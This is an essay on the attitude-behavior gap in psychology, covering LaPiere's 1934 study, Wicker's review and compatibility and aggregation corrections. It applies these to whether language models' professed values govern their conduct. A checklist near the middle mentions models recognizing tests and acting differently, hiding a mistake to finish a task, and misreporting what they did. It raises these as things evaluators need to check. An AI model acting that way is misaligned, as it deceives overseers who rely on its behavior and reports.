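# How far human attitudes and values govern behavior, and what standard that sets for an AI's endorsements

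## What it means for an endorsement to govern behavior

The attitude–behavior gap is the mismatch between what people say they favor and what they do. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, mostly by asking people about their attitudes or plans and then recording how they act. They have generally found that what people say predicts what they do, but loosely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily describe themselves as honest, cautious or caring, and researchers have started to compare those descriptions with the models' behavior too.

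In some early tests, models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with people's ratings of their behavior. The average correlation was .09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error included zero. The result for caution was the oddest. Raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models that described themselves as more guarded were rated, if anything, slightly less so.

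*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of .30 between people's attitudes and their later behavior across 426 studies, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in behavior unexplained. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people value nothing, though philosophers dispute whether someone can really hold a value that only weakly influences what they do. A weak link between a model's professed values and its behavior therefore cannot by itself show that those values are only words, unless the critic is willing to conclude the same about people. Comparing the .09 figure for models with the .30 for people does not settle how strong a link it is fair to demand, because the first concerns self-described traits compared across models and the second mostly concerns people's attitudes toward particular acts.

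No established protocol exists for setting such a standard. The steps below combine methods and arguments from psychology and philosophy: match statements to actions, measure how well the statements predict the actions, test for causation, allow for habit, check the stated reasons, decide what a failure shows, and only then set the standard and apply it.

### Attitude, value, intention, endorsement

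Take a woman, Nora, who says that eating meat is wrong. Several different things could stand behind that remark, and psychologists measure them differently.

Nora's attitude is her overall evaluation of something, such as an action, as favorable or unfavorable. Conner and Norman give a typical questionnaire item, "My avoiding red meat is…", which people complete on a scale from bad to good. Nora would mark it close to good. Researchers now often ask separately whether the act is worthwhile or healthy (the instrumental part of the attitude) and whether it is pleasant (the experiential part). Nora may well think that avoiding meat is very worthwhile but not at all pleasant, and a single score would hide that difference.

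A value is a broader aim, such as honesty or security, that a person treats as important across situations. Nora's might be sparing animals from suffering, which bears on what she eats, which shoes she buys, how she votes and what she does about the mice in the kitchen. A value does not determine a single act, so someone else could hold the same one and buy meat from a farm that treats its animals well.

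An intention here means a decision or self-instruction to perform a particular act, such as "I'll order the vegetable curry on Friday." "I'm going to eat less meat" is still a goal. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that an intention has a level as well as a degree of commitment. Nora might intend to have two meatless days a week or seven, and be more or less determined about either.

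Finally, Nora may say that she believes this and tries to live by it. That is an endorsement, meaning a claim, sincere or apparent, that a value, aim or rule is one's own and worth acting on. Telling a visitor that the office canteen serves no meat on Fridays reports a rule without endorsing it. The definition has to cover merely apparent endorsements because a listener hears the same words either way, and because nobody can assume what, if anything, lies behind a language model's words.

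On Friday Nora orders a burger. This is an attitude–behavior gap when compared with her favorable evaluation of avoiding meat, a value–action gap when compared with her concern for animals, and an intention–behavior gap when compared with her plan to have the curry. The burger clearly breaks the plan. It is harder to say how badly it conflicts with the value, since that depends on what else she cares about and what else she does for animals.

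### An AI whose developer hopes for endorsement

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has been unusually explicit about wanting a model to endorse its values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and conduct that the company intends for its general-access models. They wrote it primarily for Claude to read, and they try to explain their rules as well as state them. Anthropic uses the text in training.

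Near the end of Claude's constitution, Anthropic expresses hope for a "reflective equilibrium", a state in which Claude, after careful reflection, finds the core values to be "ones it genuinely endorses". In an earlier passage, Anthropic hopes that Claude will relate to its values without pressure or fear, as things that it too "cares about and endorses". Anthropic does not claim in either passage that these hopes have been fulfilled.

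Their reason is that values merely imposed from outside are likely to be brittle. Such values, they argue, can crack under pressure, be rationalized away, or leave an agent believing one thing and doing another. They consider values that an agent has understood, examined and endorsed to be sturdier, and compare them to a keel. This amounts to an empirical prediction that endorsement makes behavior steadier, and in that passage the prediction rests on an analogy with people.

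Askell and colleagues do not rely on the prediction alone. They put a very high priority on what they call broad safety, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. They want Claude to be safe in this sense whether or not it accepts their reasoning, though they hope it will also endorse that reasoning. They acknowledge in the preface that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals.

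In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving four Claude models the full constitution and asking each, over 25 samples, whether it endorsed the text. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence all 25 times, and each time it also raised the circularity of asking a model to evaluate the specification that shaped it. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently endorsed the text after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. These are endorsements in the sense defined above, but they don't show how any of the four models behaves when, for example, honesty is inconvenient.

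### Predicting, causing and being the reason

An endorsement governs behavior when it predicts the behavior, helps cause it, and is one of the real reasons for it. These three claims need separate tests because one can be true when another is false.

Suppose Nora grew up in a vegetarian family, which taught her that eating meat is wrong and, separately, how to cook vegetarian meals. If a friend talked her out of that opinion, she would still make lentils, because that is what she knows how to cook. Her endorsement of vegetarianism therefore predicts what she eats without causing it. A language model would be in the same position if training had independently taught it to describe itself as honest and to give honest answers. Conner and Norman stress that correlational studies cannot establish a causal effect. Measuring the attitude before the behavior helps show which came first, but it would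 not rule out a shared origin like Nora's upbringing.

An endorsement can also affect behavior without predicting it. Suppose the people who come to think eating meat is wrong are mostly heavy meat eaters. They would otherwise eat meat nine times a week, but their conviction brings that down to seven. If everyone else also eats meat seven times a week, a survey would find no difference between the two groups. A researcher might then conclude that the conviction has no effect, even though each convert eats two fewer meat meals a week because of it.

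Suppose that Nora announces her view at a party, and for months afterwards she orders vegetables around those friends because she would be embarrassed to be seen eating steak. Her declaration changed her behavior, but she wasn't acting out of concern for animals. Something similar may happen within a conversation with a language model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' stated intentions predicted their behavior substantially when the statements were still in the context window, the text a model can draw on as it responds. In that setting, an earlier statement could affect later output simply because models tend to continue a text consistently, whether or not the value it expresses was a reason for the behavior.

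The last case is the hardest to detect. Nora's doctor has forbidden her bacon. One morning she turns it down while thinking of the pig, and the pig is her reason. If she had lost her conviction overnight, she would have remembered the doctor and turned it down anyway, so an experiment that removed the conviction would find no change. Many philosophers hold that the reason for which a person acts must also be a cause of the act. On that view, the thought about the pig was a cause of her refusal, but it made no difference to the outcome, which is what experiments measure. One breakfast is also little evidence of what she eats in the rest of the year.

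Askell and colleagues want something of all three from Claude. They list trying to predict its own behavior accurately when asked as one of the safe behaviors. They expect endorsed values to hold up under pressure, which is a causal claim. They also want Claude to avoid plainly unethical acts because of its own good values, and not only because the company approves, which is a claim about its reasons for acting.

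### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence on these questions is reported as one of two numbers. The first is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities vary together. If people who intend to have more meatless days next week also tend to have more of them, r is positive. It reaches 1 only if every person's result falls exactly on an upward-sloping straight line.

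The square of r is the share of variance explained, where variance is the average squared distance of individual results from their mean. Conner and Norman report an average r of .42 between intentions and later behavior, so intentions explain about 18% of the variance in behavior. If someone predicts each person's number of meatless days from that person's intentions instead of from the group average, the squared errors are about 18% smaller on average. The typical error, counted in days, shrinks by only about 9%.

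Put that way, intentions look like a minor influence. But suppose the outcome is a simple yes or no, half of the people intend to act, and half of them do act. For 200 people, a correlation of .42 then looks like this:

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act (100 people) | 71 | 29 |
| Did not intend to act (100 people) | 29 | 71 |

If half of people intend to act and half do act, a correlation of r = .42 means that 71% of those who intend to act do so, compared with 29% of the rest. The difference between these two rates equals r (.71 − .29 = .42), so each rate lies half of r above or below 50%. Someone predicting who will act would be right 71 times in 100 if they knew people's intentions, and 50 times in 100 if they didn't.

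Explaining 18 percent of the variance and having success rates of 71 percent versus 29 percent are the same result, but the first sounds negligible and the second sounds substantial. Anyone who quotes variance explained for machines and success rates for people therefore biases the comparison against machines, perhaps without noticing.

The figures of 71 and 29 depend on the even split. If 160 of the 200 people had intended to act and only 100 did, the same correlation of .42 would mean that roughly 60% of the intenders acted, against 8% of the others. The even table also has as many people who failed to carry out an intention as people who acted without one. In real data, however, Sheeran and Webb report that the intention–behavior gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and do not, whom researchers call "inclined abstainers".

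What a correlation shows also depends on what its data points are. In most of the human studies each point is a person, so r shows whether people who profess more also do more than other people. In the 25-model comparison each point is a model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reports correlations within single models, where each point is a statement that the model rated, paired with a set of situations testing it. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behavior. A model's self-ratings could rank it correctly among other models and still be a poor guide to how its behavior varies from one situation to the next. Claude Mythos Preview endorsed its constitution 25 times out of 25, and because those answers don't vary, they can't be correlated with anything, however the model behaves.

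The other number, the standardized difference or d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and roughly the typical distance of an individual from the mean. If people eat meat at eight meals a week on average, with a standard deviation of four, and a group given a persuasive leaflet averages six, then d = (8 − 6) / 4 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts effects measured in different units on one scale. If the same leaflet raised people's intention to avoid meat by one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 1.25, d would be 0.8, and a researcher could say that the leaflet changed people's intentions more than it changed how often they ate meat.

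Conner and Norman use the conventional labels for both numbers. A correlation of .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large, while a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A "medium" effect in an experiment is somewhat smaller than a "medium" correlation in a survey, because with two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about .24.

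## What LaPiere's study compared, and what it left unmatched

Richard LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), the most famous study of the attitude–behavior gap, counts how many hotels and restaurants served two Chinese travelers and how many of the same businesses later wrote that they would not. It reports neither a correlation nor a standardized difference.

In earlier research, published in 1928, the Stanford sociologist LaPiere asked people in France and England, in ordinary conversation, whether they would let a Black person live in their home. Most of the French said yes and most of the English said no, and English hotels more often had a policy of excluding guests who were not white than French hotels did. Attitudes seemed to match practice, but a hotel's policy is also something that a hotelier says, as the university lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour* point out, so LaPiere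 had only compared statements with other statements.

Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere traveled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple. The country restricted Chinese immigration, several states kept Chinese residents from owning land or marrying white people, and he worried about how his companions would be treated. They visited 251 establishments: 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafes. Only one refused them, which LaPiere described as a "rather inferior auto-camp". He judged that they received "more than ordinary consideration" at 72 of the restaurants and cafes.

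About six months after each visit, LaPiere mailed the establishment a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He got 128 answers, a response rate of 51%. He also collected 128 answers from establishments that the three had never visited. *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives these totals:

| Answer | Visited | Not visited |
|---|---|---|
| No | 118 (92%) | 113 (88%) |
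| Not sure | 9 (7%) | 14 (11%) |
| Yes | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The places LaPiere had not visited serve as a check on whether the visit itself changed the answers. If meeting the couple had made owners friendlier or more hostile toward Chinese guests, the two columns should differ, but they hardly do. The second column cannot show how the unvisited places would have treated the couple, since LaPiere never took them there.

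### Who answered, and about whom

LaPiere's data do not show that any of the more than one hundred hotelkeepers and restaurateurs said one thing and did another. A desk clerk or waiter usually met the guests, while a manager or owner probably answered the mail. At a small tourist home the same person may have done both, but the totals do not separate those cases from the rest.

The letter and the visit also concerned different guests. The letter mentioned only "members of the Chinese race", and in the 1930s many Americans would have imagined a crude stereotype. The people who arrived were well dressed and charming, spoke unaccented English and were, in LaPiere's words, "skillful smilers". In 1970 the psychologist Icek Ajzen and colleagues wrote that a matching question would have had to describe a confident, well-to-do young couple in the company of an educated, older white man. An owner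 could answer no to LaPiere's question and yes to that one without contradiction.

The white man's presence may have vouched for the couple or made a refusal more embarrassing. We can partly check this from LaPiere's records. Businesses served the couple 31 times without him, and at most one refused them in his absence, since there was only one refusal on the whole trip. If the written answers had predicted well how businesses would act, most of the couple's attempts without him should have failed.

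Some owners may have changed their minds in the six months between the visit and the question, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did so in the same direction. The order of events is a more serious problem. LaPiere observed the behavior first and asked the question afterwards, so the answers could not have predicted the behavior, and nobody knows what the owners would have written before the couple arrived. Some later accounts reverse the order, which makes the study look like a failed prediction. Failing to live up to a value usually means professing it and then falling short, but an owner who served the Chinese couple in July did not write "no" until January.

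Of the 250 businesses LaPiere wrote to, 122 never replied, and perhaps the more tolerant owners were more likely to throw the letter away. Even if all 122 would have answered yes, the 118 refusals would still make up 47% of the total, against a single refusal in person. Missing replies may have exaggerated the discrepancy, but they can't fully explain it.

Probably none of these faults alone produced the discrepancy, which is so large that a better-designed study would probably have found one too. But the faults do change what it means. LaPiere found that written answers from businesses were a terrible guide to how their staff treated one attractive couple. That is worth knowing, but it is much narrower than the claim that people do not act on their attitudes.

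LaPiere's counts also can't show whether the owners' answers predicted which of them were more likely to serve the couple, which is what most later research set out to measure. Nearly every establishment served the couple, so there was almost no variation in conduct for the answers to explain, just as there was none in Claude Mythos Preview's 25 endorsements out of 25. Perhaps the nine owners who were unsure ran friendlier hotels than the 118 who said no, but LaPiere's data could not show it. A survey can be badly wrong about how many people will do something and still rank them correctly by how likely they are to do it, or get the overall rate right and rank them no better than chance.

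Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian's 2005 study came closer to a fair comparison, with employers in place of hotels. As Jerolmack and Khan report in *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), employers' answers about a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record implied that 61.7% would call him back. When such applicants actually applied, 14.7% of employers did. This study also compared only overall rates, but its employers behaved worse than they said they would, whereas LaPiere's proprietors had behaved better. As early as 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton suspected that Northerners treated Black people less favorably than they talked about them, and that some Southerners treated them more favorably. So we can't correct for the gap simply by assuming that people exaggerate their virtues.

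The psychologist Donald Campbell went further and argued that results like LaPiere's need not involve any inconsistency. In his view, which Kaiser and colleagues develop, words and deeds can express the same disposition and differ only in how difficult they are. It is harder to turn away a polite couple at the desk than to write "no" on a form.

### What LaPiere thought he had found

LaPiere did not conclude that attitudes have no influence on behavior. By "social attitude" he meant a pattern of behavior that people show in particular social situations, which was a common usage at the time. Bogardus, in *Immigration and Race Attitudes* (1928), defined an attitude as "an established tendency to act", and *Topical Summaries of Current Literature*, a 1933 survey of definitions, lists several writers who equated attitudes with behavior patterns. Others were already moving toward the modern sense.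 In *Experimental Social Psychology* (1931), Murphy and Murphy treated attitudes as tendencies that people put into words or could put into words.

If an attitude is a tendency to act, then an innkeeper who regularly gives Chinese guests a room has an accommodating attitude, whatever he writes in a letter. The letter records what LaPiere called "a verbal response to a symbolic situation", in this case a written answer to a written question. The innkeeper's answer might match what he would do if a Chinese couple walked in, but LaPiere saw no assurance that it would. LaPiere accepted questionnaires for matters that stay symbolic, such as political opinions. But he thought that attitudes that appear in dealings between people had to be "derived from a study of human beings behaving in actual social situations".

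This is why Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misinterpreted the study. They say the discrepancy was between true attitudes, meaning tendencies to act, and whatever an attitude questionnaire measures. Frymier and Nadler (2017), for example, tell students in a textbook chapter, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, that LaPiere concluded that attitudes did not influence behavior. Jerolmack and Khan, who admire the study, mistakenly say that LaPiere called the proprietors, when he wrote to them.

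LaPiere did not measure attitudes in the modern sense of evaluations, because he never asked whether the owners thought well or badly of Chinese guests. His question, "Will you accept…?", was about an intention, as *Attitudes and Behaviour* notes, and an owner could equally have read it as a question about house rules. Some owners did have such rules. In 1939 a trade magazine for motor-court owners asked its readers what they would do if a white family arrived with a Black maid. According to the Society for Commercial Archeology's *Colbrook Motel*, three of the seven who responded would not accept Black guests under any circumstances, and one of those three, in Las Vegas, New Mexico, described a strict rule that also excluded Chinese guests. That owner plainly endorsed his rule. Another owner might have written "no" to LaPiere because his regular customers expected it, and his answer would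 then have been closer to reporting a rule than to giving his own opinion of Chinese guests.

In 2010 the *International Journal of Epidemiology* reprinted LaPiere's article with several commentaries. In one of them, *Not all attitudes are created equal*, Sechrest (2010) uses "attitude" as LaPiere did and calls it nonsense to worry that attitudes may not relate to behavior, because attitudes are behavior, or at least researchers infer them only from behavior. He is right about the inference, since filling in a form is something a person does, at a particular time and for a particular reader. But if "attitude" simply means how someone tends to act, then attitudes match conduct by definition, and we can no longer ask whether a professed value governs what people do. It is more useful to distinguish attitudes from conduct and treat professing an attitude as a further piece of behavior that needs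 explaining. The same applies to language models, since a model that fills in a questionnaire about honesty is producing text, as it does when it answers a customer.

Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, praises the study for measuring real incidents outside the laboratory, considers it relatively robust, and adds that nobody could replicate it today. One reason is surely that since 1964 American law has barred hotels and restaurants from refusing guests because of their race, and few owners would now put such a refusal in writing. Another is that LaPiere did not get consent from the staff or the couple. Lee (2010), in *LaPiere and methodological opportunism*, places the study alongside a long literature on consent and deception in research. Much of the study's force came from keeping its subjects unaware, because people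 who do not know they are in an experiment have no reason to behave well for the experimenter.

### Wicker's review

LaPiere came to feel that he had been ignored. In 1969 he wrote that his study "did nothing to discourage the development of the paper-and-pencil tests" on which social scientists relied. That same year the psychologist Allan Wicker published a review that made the problem much harder to ignore. Wicker (1969) observed that psychologists had written thousands of pages on how attitudes form and change, perhaps partly because they assumed that attitudes have something to do with social behavior. He collected the studies that had tested this assumption.

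Frymier and Nadler put the number of studies at 42, on subjects that included ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding. The correlations between attitude and behavior ranged from near zero to .60, but few exceeded .30. *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives the average as about .15, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. At that correlation, if half of the people favor an act and half perform it, 57.5% of those in favor do it, compared with 42.5% of the rest.

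Wicker judged it considerably more likely that attitudes would turn out "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them. He then went well beyond this, finding "little evidence to support the postulated existence of stable, underlying attitudes within the individual" that shape both what people say and what they do. Low correlations could mean that no such attitudes exist, or that researchers had paired questions with acts that didn't match them. *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation* (Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, 2018) describes some of Wicker's material that gives reason to suspect such a mismatch.

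In the 15 studies of job attitudes that Victor Vroom pooled in 1964, the correlation between employees' attitudes toward their work and their performance was only .14, and one doubtful study with an unusually high figure had inflated it. But as Kruglanski and colleagues point out, "attitude toward work" might mean attitude toward the tasks, the company or the wages. Someone can like all three and still be bad at the job. The performance scores were also employers' ratings, which reflect the employer's opinions as well as the employee's conduct.

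Lois Dean's 1958 study of factory workers has a similar weakness. Roughly 80% attended no union meetings, and 91% of these absentees had a favorable attitude toward the union. But Dean was comparing approval of an organization with attendance at its meetings, and many people approve of their union without wanting to spend an evening at a meeting. A more specific question did separate the groups. Among attendees, 69% thought that working conditions had improved since the union arrived, compared with 37% of non-attendees, though going to meetings may have persuaded them of it. Dean also found, by observing the meetings, that workers overstated how often they went. She suspected that they were reporting how often they pictured themselves going, or thought they should go. If she had relied on these reports, attitudes and behavior might have appeared to match more closely, but only because the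 reports were inaccurate.

Lawrence Linn's 1965 study is harder to dismiss because the question named nearly the same act that he later requested. Linn asked white women whether they would be willing to be photographed with a Black man in a picture that many people would see. Later he asked them to consent to such a photograph, supposedly for a racial integration program. The two responses did not match for 59% of the women, and the discrepancy was largest among those who had expressed more positive attitudes. That last finding is partly arithmetic, since a woman who had rejected the idea from the start could not agree to less than she had said she would. Fear probably explains much of the rest. In the early 1960s, a white woman could lose her social standing over such a photograph, and it could put both people in danger. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that avoiding punishment became the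 stronger goal, in which case the women may have sincerely favored integration and still declined. Linn's study therefore shows that careful wording does not eliminate the discrepancy when one answer is hypothetical and the other has consequences.

Wicker's critics also objected to where his evidence came from. Frymier and Nadler report that he drew mainly on laboratory experiments, and that surveys of people in ordinary settings found stronger and more consistent relationships between attitudes and behavior. The best example is voting, for which Jerolmack and Khan mention correlations as high as .85, but pollsters ask about almost exactly the choice that voters are about to make. Many of the older studies instead compared a broad attitude with one narrow act, a mismatch that Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's compatibility rule later addressed.

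Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson's 1976 review, *Attitudes and behavior*, reached a milder conclusion than Wicker's. Most studies did find a positive relationship, large enough to suggest something important was at work, but too weak for researchers to use people's answers as "mechanical substitutes" for observing their behavior. Later estimates support this. *How Affectively-Based and Cognitively-Based Attitudes Drive Intergroup Behaviours* gives an average correlation of .32 between attitudes toward social groups and discrimination. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* gives .41 for attitudes and behavior more generally, under average social pressure and difficulty. Wicker was right that the relationship is loose, but the evidence from job ratings and union meetings was too weak to support his doubt that people have stable attitudes at all.

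### What a comparison of words and deeds has to match

The faults in these studies suggest what to check before treating a mismatch between what someone says and what they do as evidence about their values. The same checks apply to a language model, with some adjustments.

- Did the same agent speak and act? A developer's published principles resemble the owner's letter, and the chatbot that a customer meets resembles the desk clerk. Even with one model, researchers need the same version under the same standing instructions.
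- Did the answer express an evaluation, an intention or a rule? A model that recites its developer's policy on deception may only be reporting the house rules.
- Did the question describe the case that arose? "Would you deceive a user?" is a long way from a test in which the model summarizes a report and leaves out an awkward figure.
- Who else was present, and did the agent know that anyone was watching? LaPiere's hosts did not know. If a model can recognize a test, its conduct there may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.
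- Which came first, and how much time passed? For a model, the equivalent of six months may be the start of a new conversation, where its earlier answer is no longer in view.
- Which cases are missing? Half of LaPiere's businesses never replied, and models sometimes decline to answer questions about themselves.
- Who recorded the conduct? Dean's workers overstated their attendance, and a model's account of what it did needs the same checking against a log. Ratings by other people bring in the raters' opinions, which is a reason for caution about the correlation of .09 across 25 models as well as about Vroom's .14.
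- Did the deed cost more than the words? Linn's women risked far more by posing for the photograph than by agreeing to it on paper. A model can likewise profess candor in one sentence and then face a task that it can complete only by hiding a mistake.
- Is the claim about how often the agent acts, or about which agents act more than others? LaPiere's counts bear only on how often, and a correlation bears only on who does more.

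## Matching the question to the act in detail, number and cost

Mismatches like those in Wicker's review can make people's words and deeds look further apart than they are. Psychologists have developed corrections, some of them large. But each correction changes what the resulting number means, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a standard.

### Asking about the act itself

*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes behavior by four elements: target, action, context and time. If Nora orders a vegetable curry in the canteen on Friday, the target is the curry, the action is ordering, the context is the canteen and the time is Friday. A question is compatible with an act when it specifies the same elements in the same detail. "Do you approve of vegetarianism?" specifies almost none of them. Ajzen and Fishbein concluded from the existing research that attitudes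 predict behavior strongly only when the question and the act share at least the same target and action.

The clearest example comes from Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*. They followed 244 married women in a Midwestern city for two years and compared their attitudes with whether they used the birth control pill. The more closely the question described the behavior, the better the answer predicted it:

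| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

The broadest attitude explained less than 1% of the variance in pill use, and the narrowest explained about a third. The broad question predicted pill use poorly because a woman who approves of birth control may use another method or want a baby. Most of the improvement came from naming the pill and then the act of using it. Adding the two-year period made little difference, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on target and action. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) also cites a 1995 review by Stephen Kraus that pooled eight studies in which researchers had deliberately varied how closely the attitude question matched the act. Specific attitudes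 again predicted specific acts better than general attitudes did.

Even a well-matched question predicts behavior less well as time passes. Davidson and Jaccard found that attitudes and behavior were more weakly related after two years than after one, and among women whose attitudes had changed during the first year. The relationship was also weaker when the outcome depended on events outside a woman's control. This especially affects having a child, the other behavior they studied, because a woman who wants a child may not be able to have one.

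Matching the question to the act improves prediction, but it doesn't necessarily show that people live by their values. In 1937 Stephen Corey compared students' attitudes toward cheating with an objective measure of whether they cheated, and found a correlation of only .02. He could probably have raised it by asking, "Would you change an answer on this quiz if nobody could find out?" Some of the students who cheated might have said yes, and their answers would then have matched their conduct. But any of them who had also called cheating wrong would still have acted against that opinion. A very specific question measures something close to an intention, and a person's intentions can predict her conduct well even if her values have little influence on either.

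Even when the attitude and the behavior are described in similar words, the measure of behavior can miss what people meant. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ran into this problem in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which studied what people want from chatbots. In their data, 1,396 people said how important it was that responses be, for example, factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. If stated priorities matched ratings, people who gave priority to factuality should have rewarded factual responses more than other people did.

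Chen and colleagues first scored each response by computer, counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content and cautious phrases as a sign of safety. With these scores, people's priorities had no detectable connection with the attributes they rewarded. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model's responses were. With these opinions, people gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on the attributes they themselves had prioritized. The average coefficient, which measures how much more weight people gave to an attribute they had called more important, was 0.85 rating points, compared with 0.00 for the computer's scores.

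The computer's scores were probably the problem, because the density of numbers and capitalized words in a response was almost unrelated to how factual people thought it was. The connection disappeared when Chen and colleagues deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so people were not simply rewarding models that were good at everything. Still, the researchers added the comparison after writing their analysis plan, and other people's opinion of a model is only an indirect measure of the response someone read.

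The connection was also weak in practical terms. The survey never asked about length, yet on a scale of 1 to 100, a response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. People's ranking of the surveyed attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length, but people who had specifically asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Adding personal information of any kind improved the accuracy of predicting which response someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points.

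### Counting more than one act

Nora's concern for animals is relevant to thousands of acts, so a compatible measure of her behavior would have to include many of them. Her dinner on any one evening also depends on the menu, how hungry she is and who is cooking. Those influences vary and largely cancel out over a hundred meals, while her concern for animals influences her choice in the same direction each time.

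Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, tested this idea with 44 residents of a medium-sized town. They measured the residents' attitudes toward the environment and, over the next eight months, offered them opportunities to help protect it, such as signing petitions and recycling. The attitude scores correlated .29 on average with the individual acts and .62 with an index that combined them. With only 44 people, the true correlation with the index could plausibly be anywhere from about .40 to .77, but even the low end is higher than .29.

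The gain is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each of k acts has a correlation of r with the attitude, and that the acts have an average correlation of p with one another. Put the attitude and every act on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between the attitude and the sum of the acts, meaning their joint variation before anyone rescales it into a correlation, is then kr, because each act contributes r. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)p, because each act contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of acts contributes p. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the new correlation:

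kr / √(k + k(k − 1)p) = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)p))

If r is .25, p is .2 and there are 10 acts, the multiplier is √(10 / 2.8), or 1.89, and the correlation rises from .25 to about .47. The attitude explains 22% of the variance instead of 6%, even though people have not become more consistent.

Each additional act raises the correlation by less than the one before. With p at .2, the multiplier cannot exceed √(1 / .2), or about 2.24, so even a thousand acts would raise a correlation of .25 only to just under .56. Near-duplicate acts add little from the start, because whatever disturbs one tends to disturb the others. With p at .8, ten acts raise the same correlation only to .28.

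The formula also suggests that Weigel and Newman's residents acted inconsistently. Their attitudes correlated about 2.1 times as strongly with the index of all their acts as with single acts. If the index simply added up the acts, a difference that large requires the average correlation between acts to be below about .22, however many acts there were. Someone who did one good thing for the environment was therefore only slightly more likely than average to do another. Even so, the residents' attitudes predicted their overall record well.

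Which figure to use depends on the question. For predicting whether a particular resident will sign a particular petition, the relevant figure is still .29, not .62. For many values the overall record matters most, and one burger doesn't show that Nora doesn't care about animals. But a single act can matter more than the average, as when a bookkeeper handles 999 accounts honestly and steals everything in the thousandth. Researchers should also choose which acts to count before looking at the results, because they can inflate an aggregate by leaving out acts that didn't correlate with the attitude.

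### Correcting for unreliable measures

Someone who fills in the same attitude questionnaire twice in one week may get slightly different scores without having changed their mind. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than this noise. Noise in the measure of either attitude or behavior weakens the correlation between the two. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of .30, with reliabilities of .8 for the attitude measure and .5 for the behavior measure, becomes .30 / √(.8 × .5), or about .47.

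Correcting a correlation for unreliable measurement can give a reasonable estimate of how closely the attitude and the behavior would correlate if researchers could measure both perfectly. But unreliable measurement does not explain every low correlation. Corey's scale for attitudes toward cheating was highly reliable. Even if both of his measures had had a reliability of only .5, the correction would have raised his correlation of .02 to .04.

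Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, show how much the correction can change correlations. They surveyed 787 people in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, using 50 questions about what people had done for the environment and 48 about their opinions, norms and intentions concerning the same kinds of acts. From these they built five scales. Before correction, the ten correlations between the scales were all at least .65. After correction, eight were 1.0 and the other two were .83 and .94.

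The eight perfect correlations are less impressive than they look, because each was between two scales that shared some questions. If someone misreads a shared question, the same mistake enters both scores, but the formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. The .83 is more informative, because it is the correlation between the 50 questions about past acts and the 48 other statements. But people reported their own acts on the same questionnaire as their opinions, and Dean's factory workers show how much such reports can differ from an observer's records.

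The correction is easy to misuse. If researchers underestimate the reliabilities, the corrected correlation will be too high. For example, an observed correlation of .45 with reliabilities of .5 and .4 becomes 1.01, which is impossible. The corrected figure also doesn't show how well anyone can predict behavior in practice, since they will have only the noisy answers to work from. It would be unfair to compare a corrected correlation for people with an uncorrected one for language models, or the reverse.

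A worse mistake is to treat inconsistent behavior as measurement error. If Nora eats curry one Friday and a burger the next, the canteen's till records are accurate and need no correction, unlike a record that lists her curry as a burger. A researcher who estimates reliability from how well people's choices agree from one Friday to another, and then corrects for the disagreement, removes some of the inconsistency the study was supposed to measure. The result describes how people's attitudes relate to their average tendencies, which may be worth knowing, but it hides how often they depart from those tendencies.

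### Allowing for what an act costs

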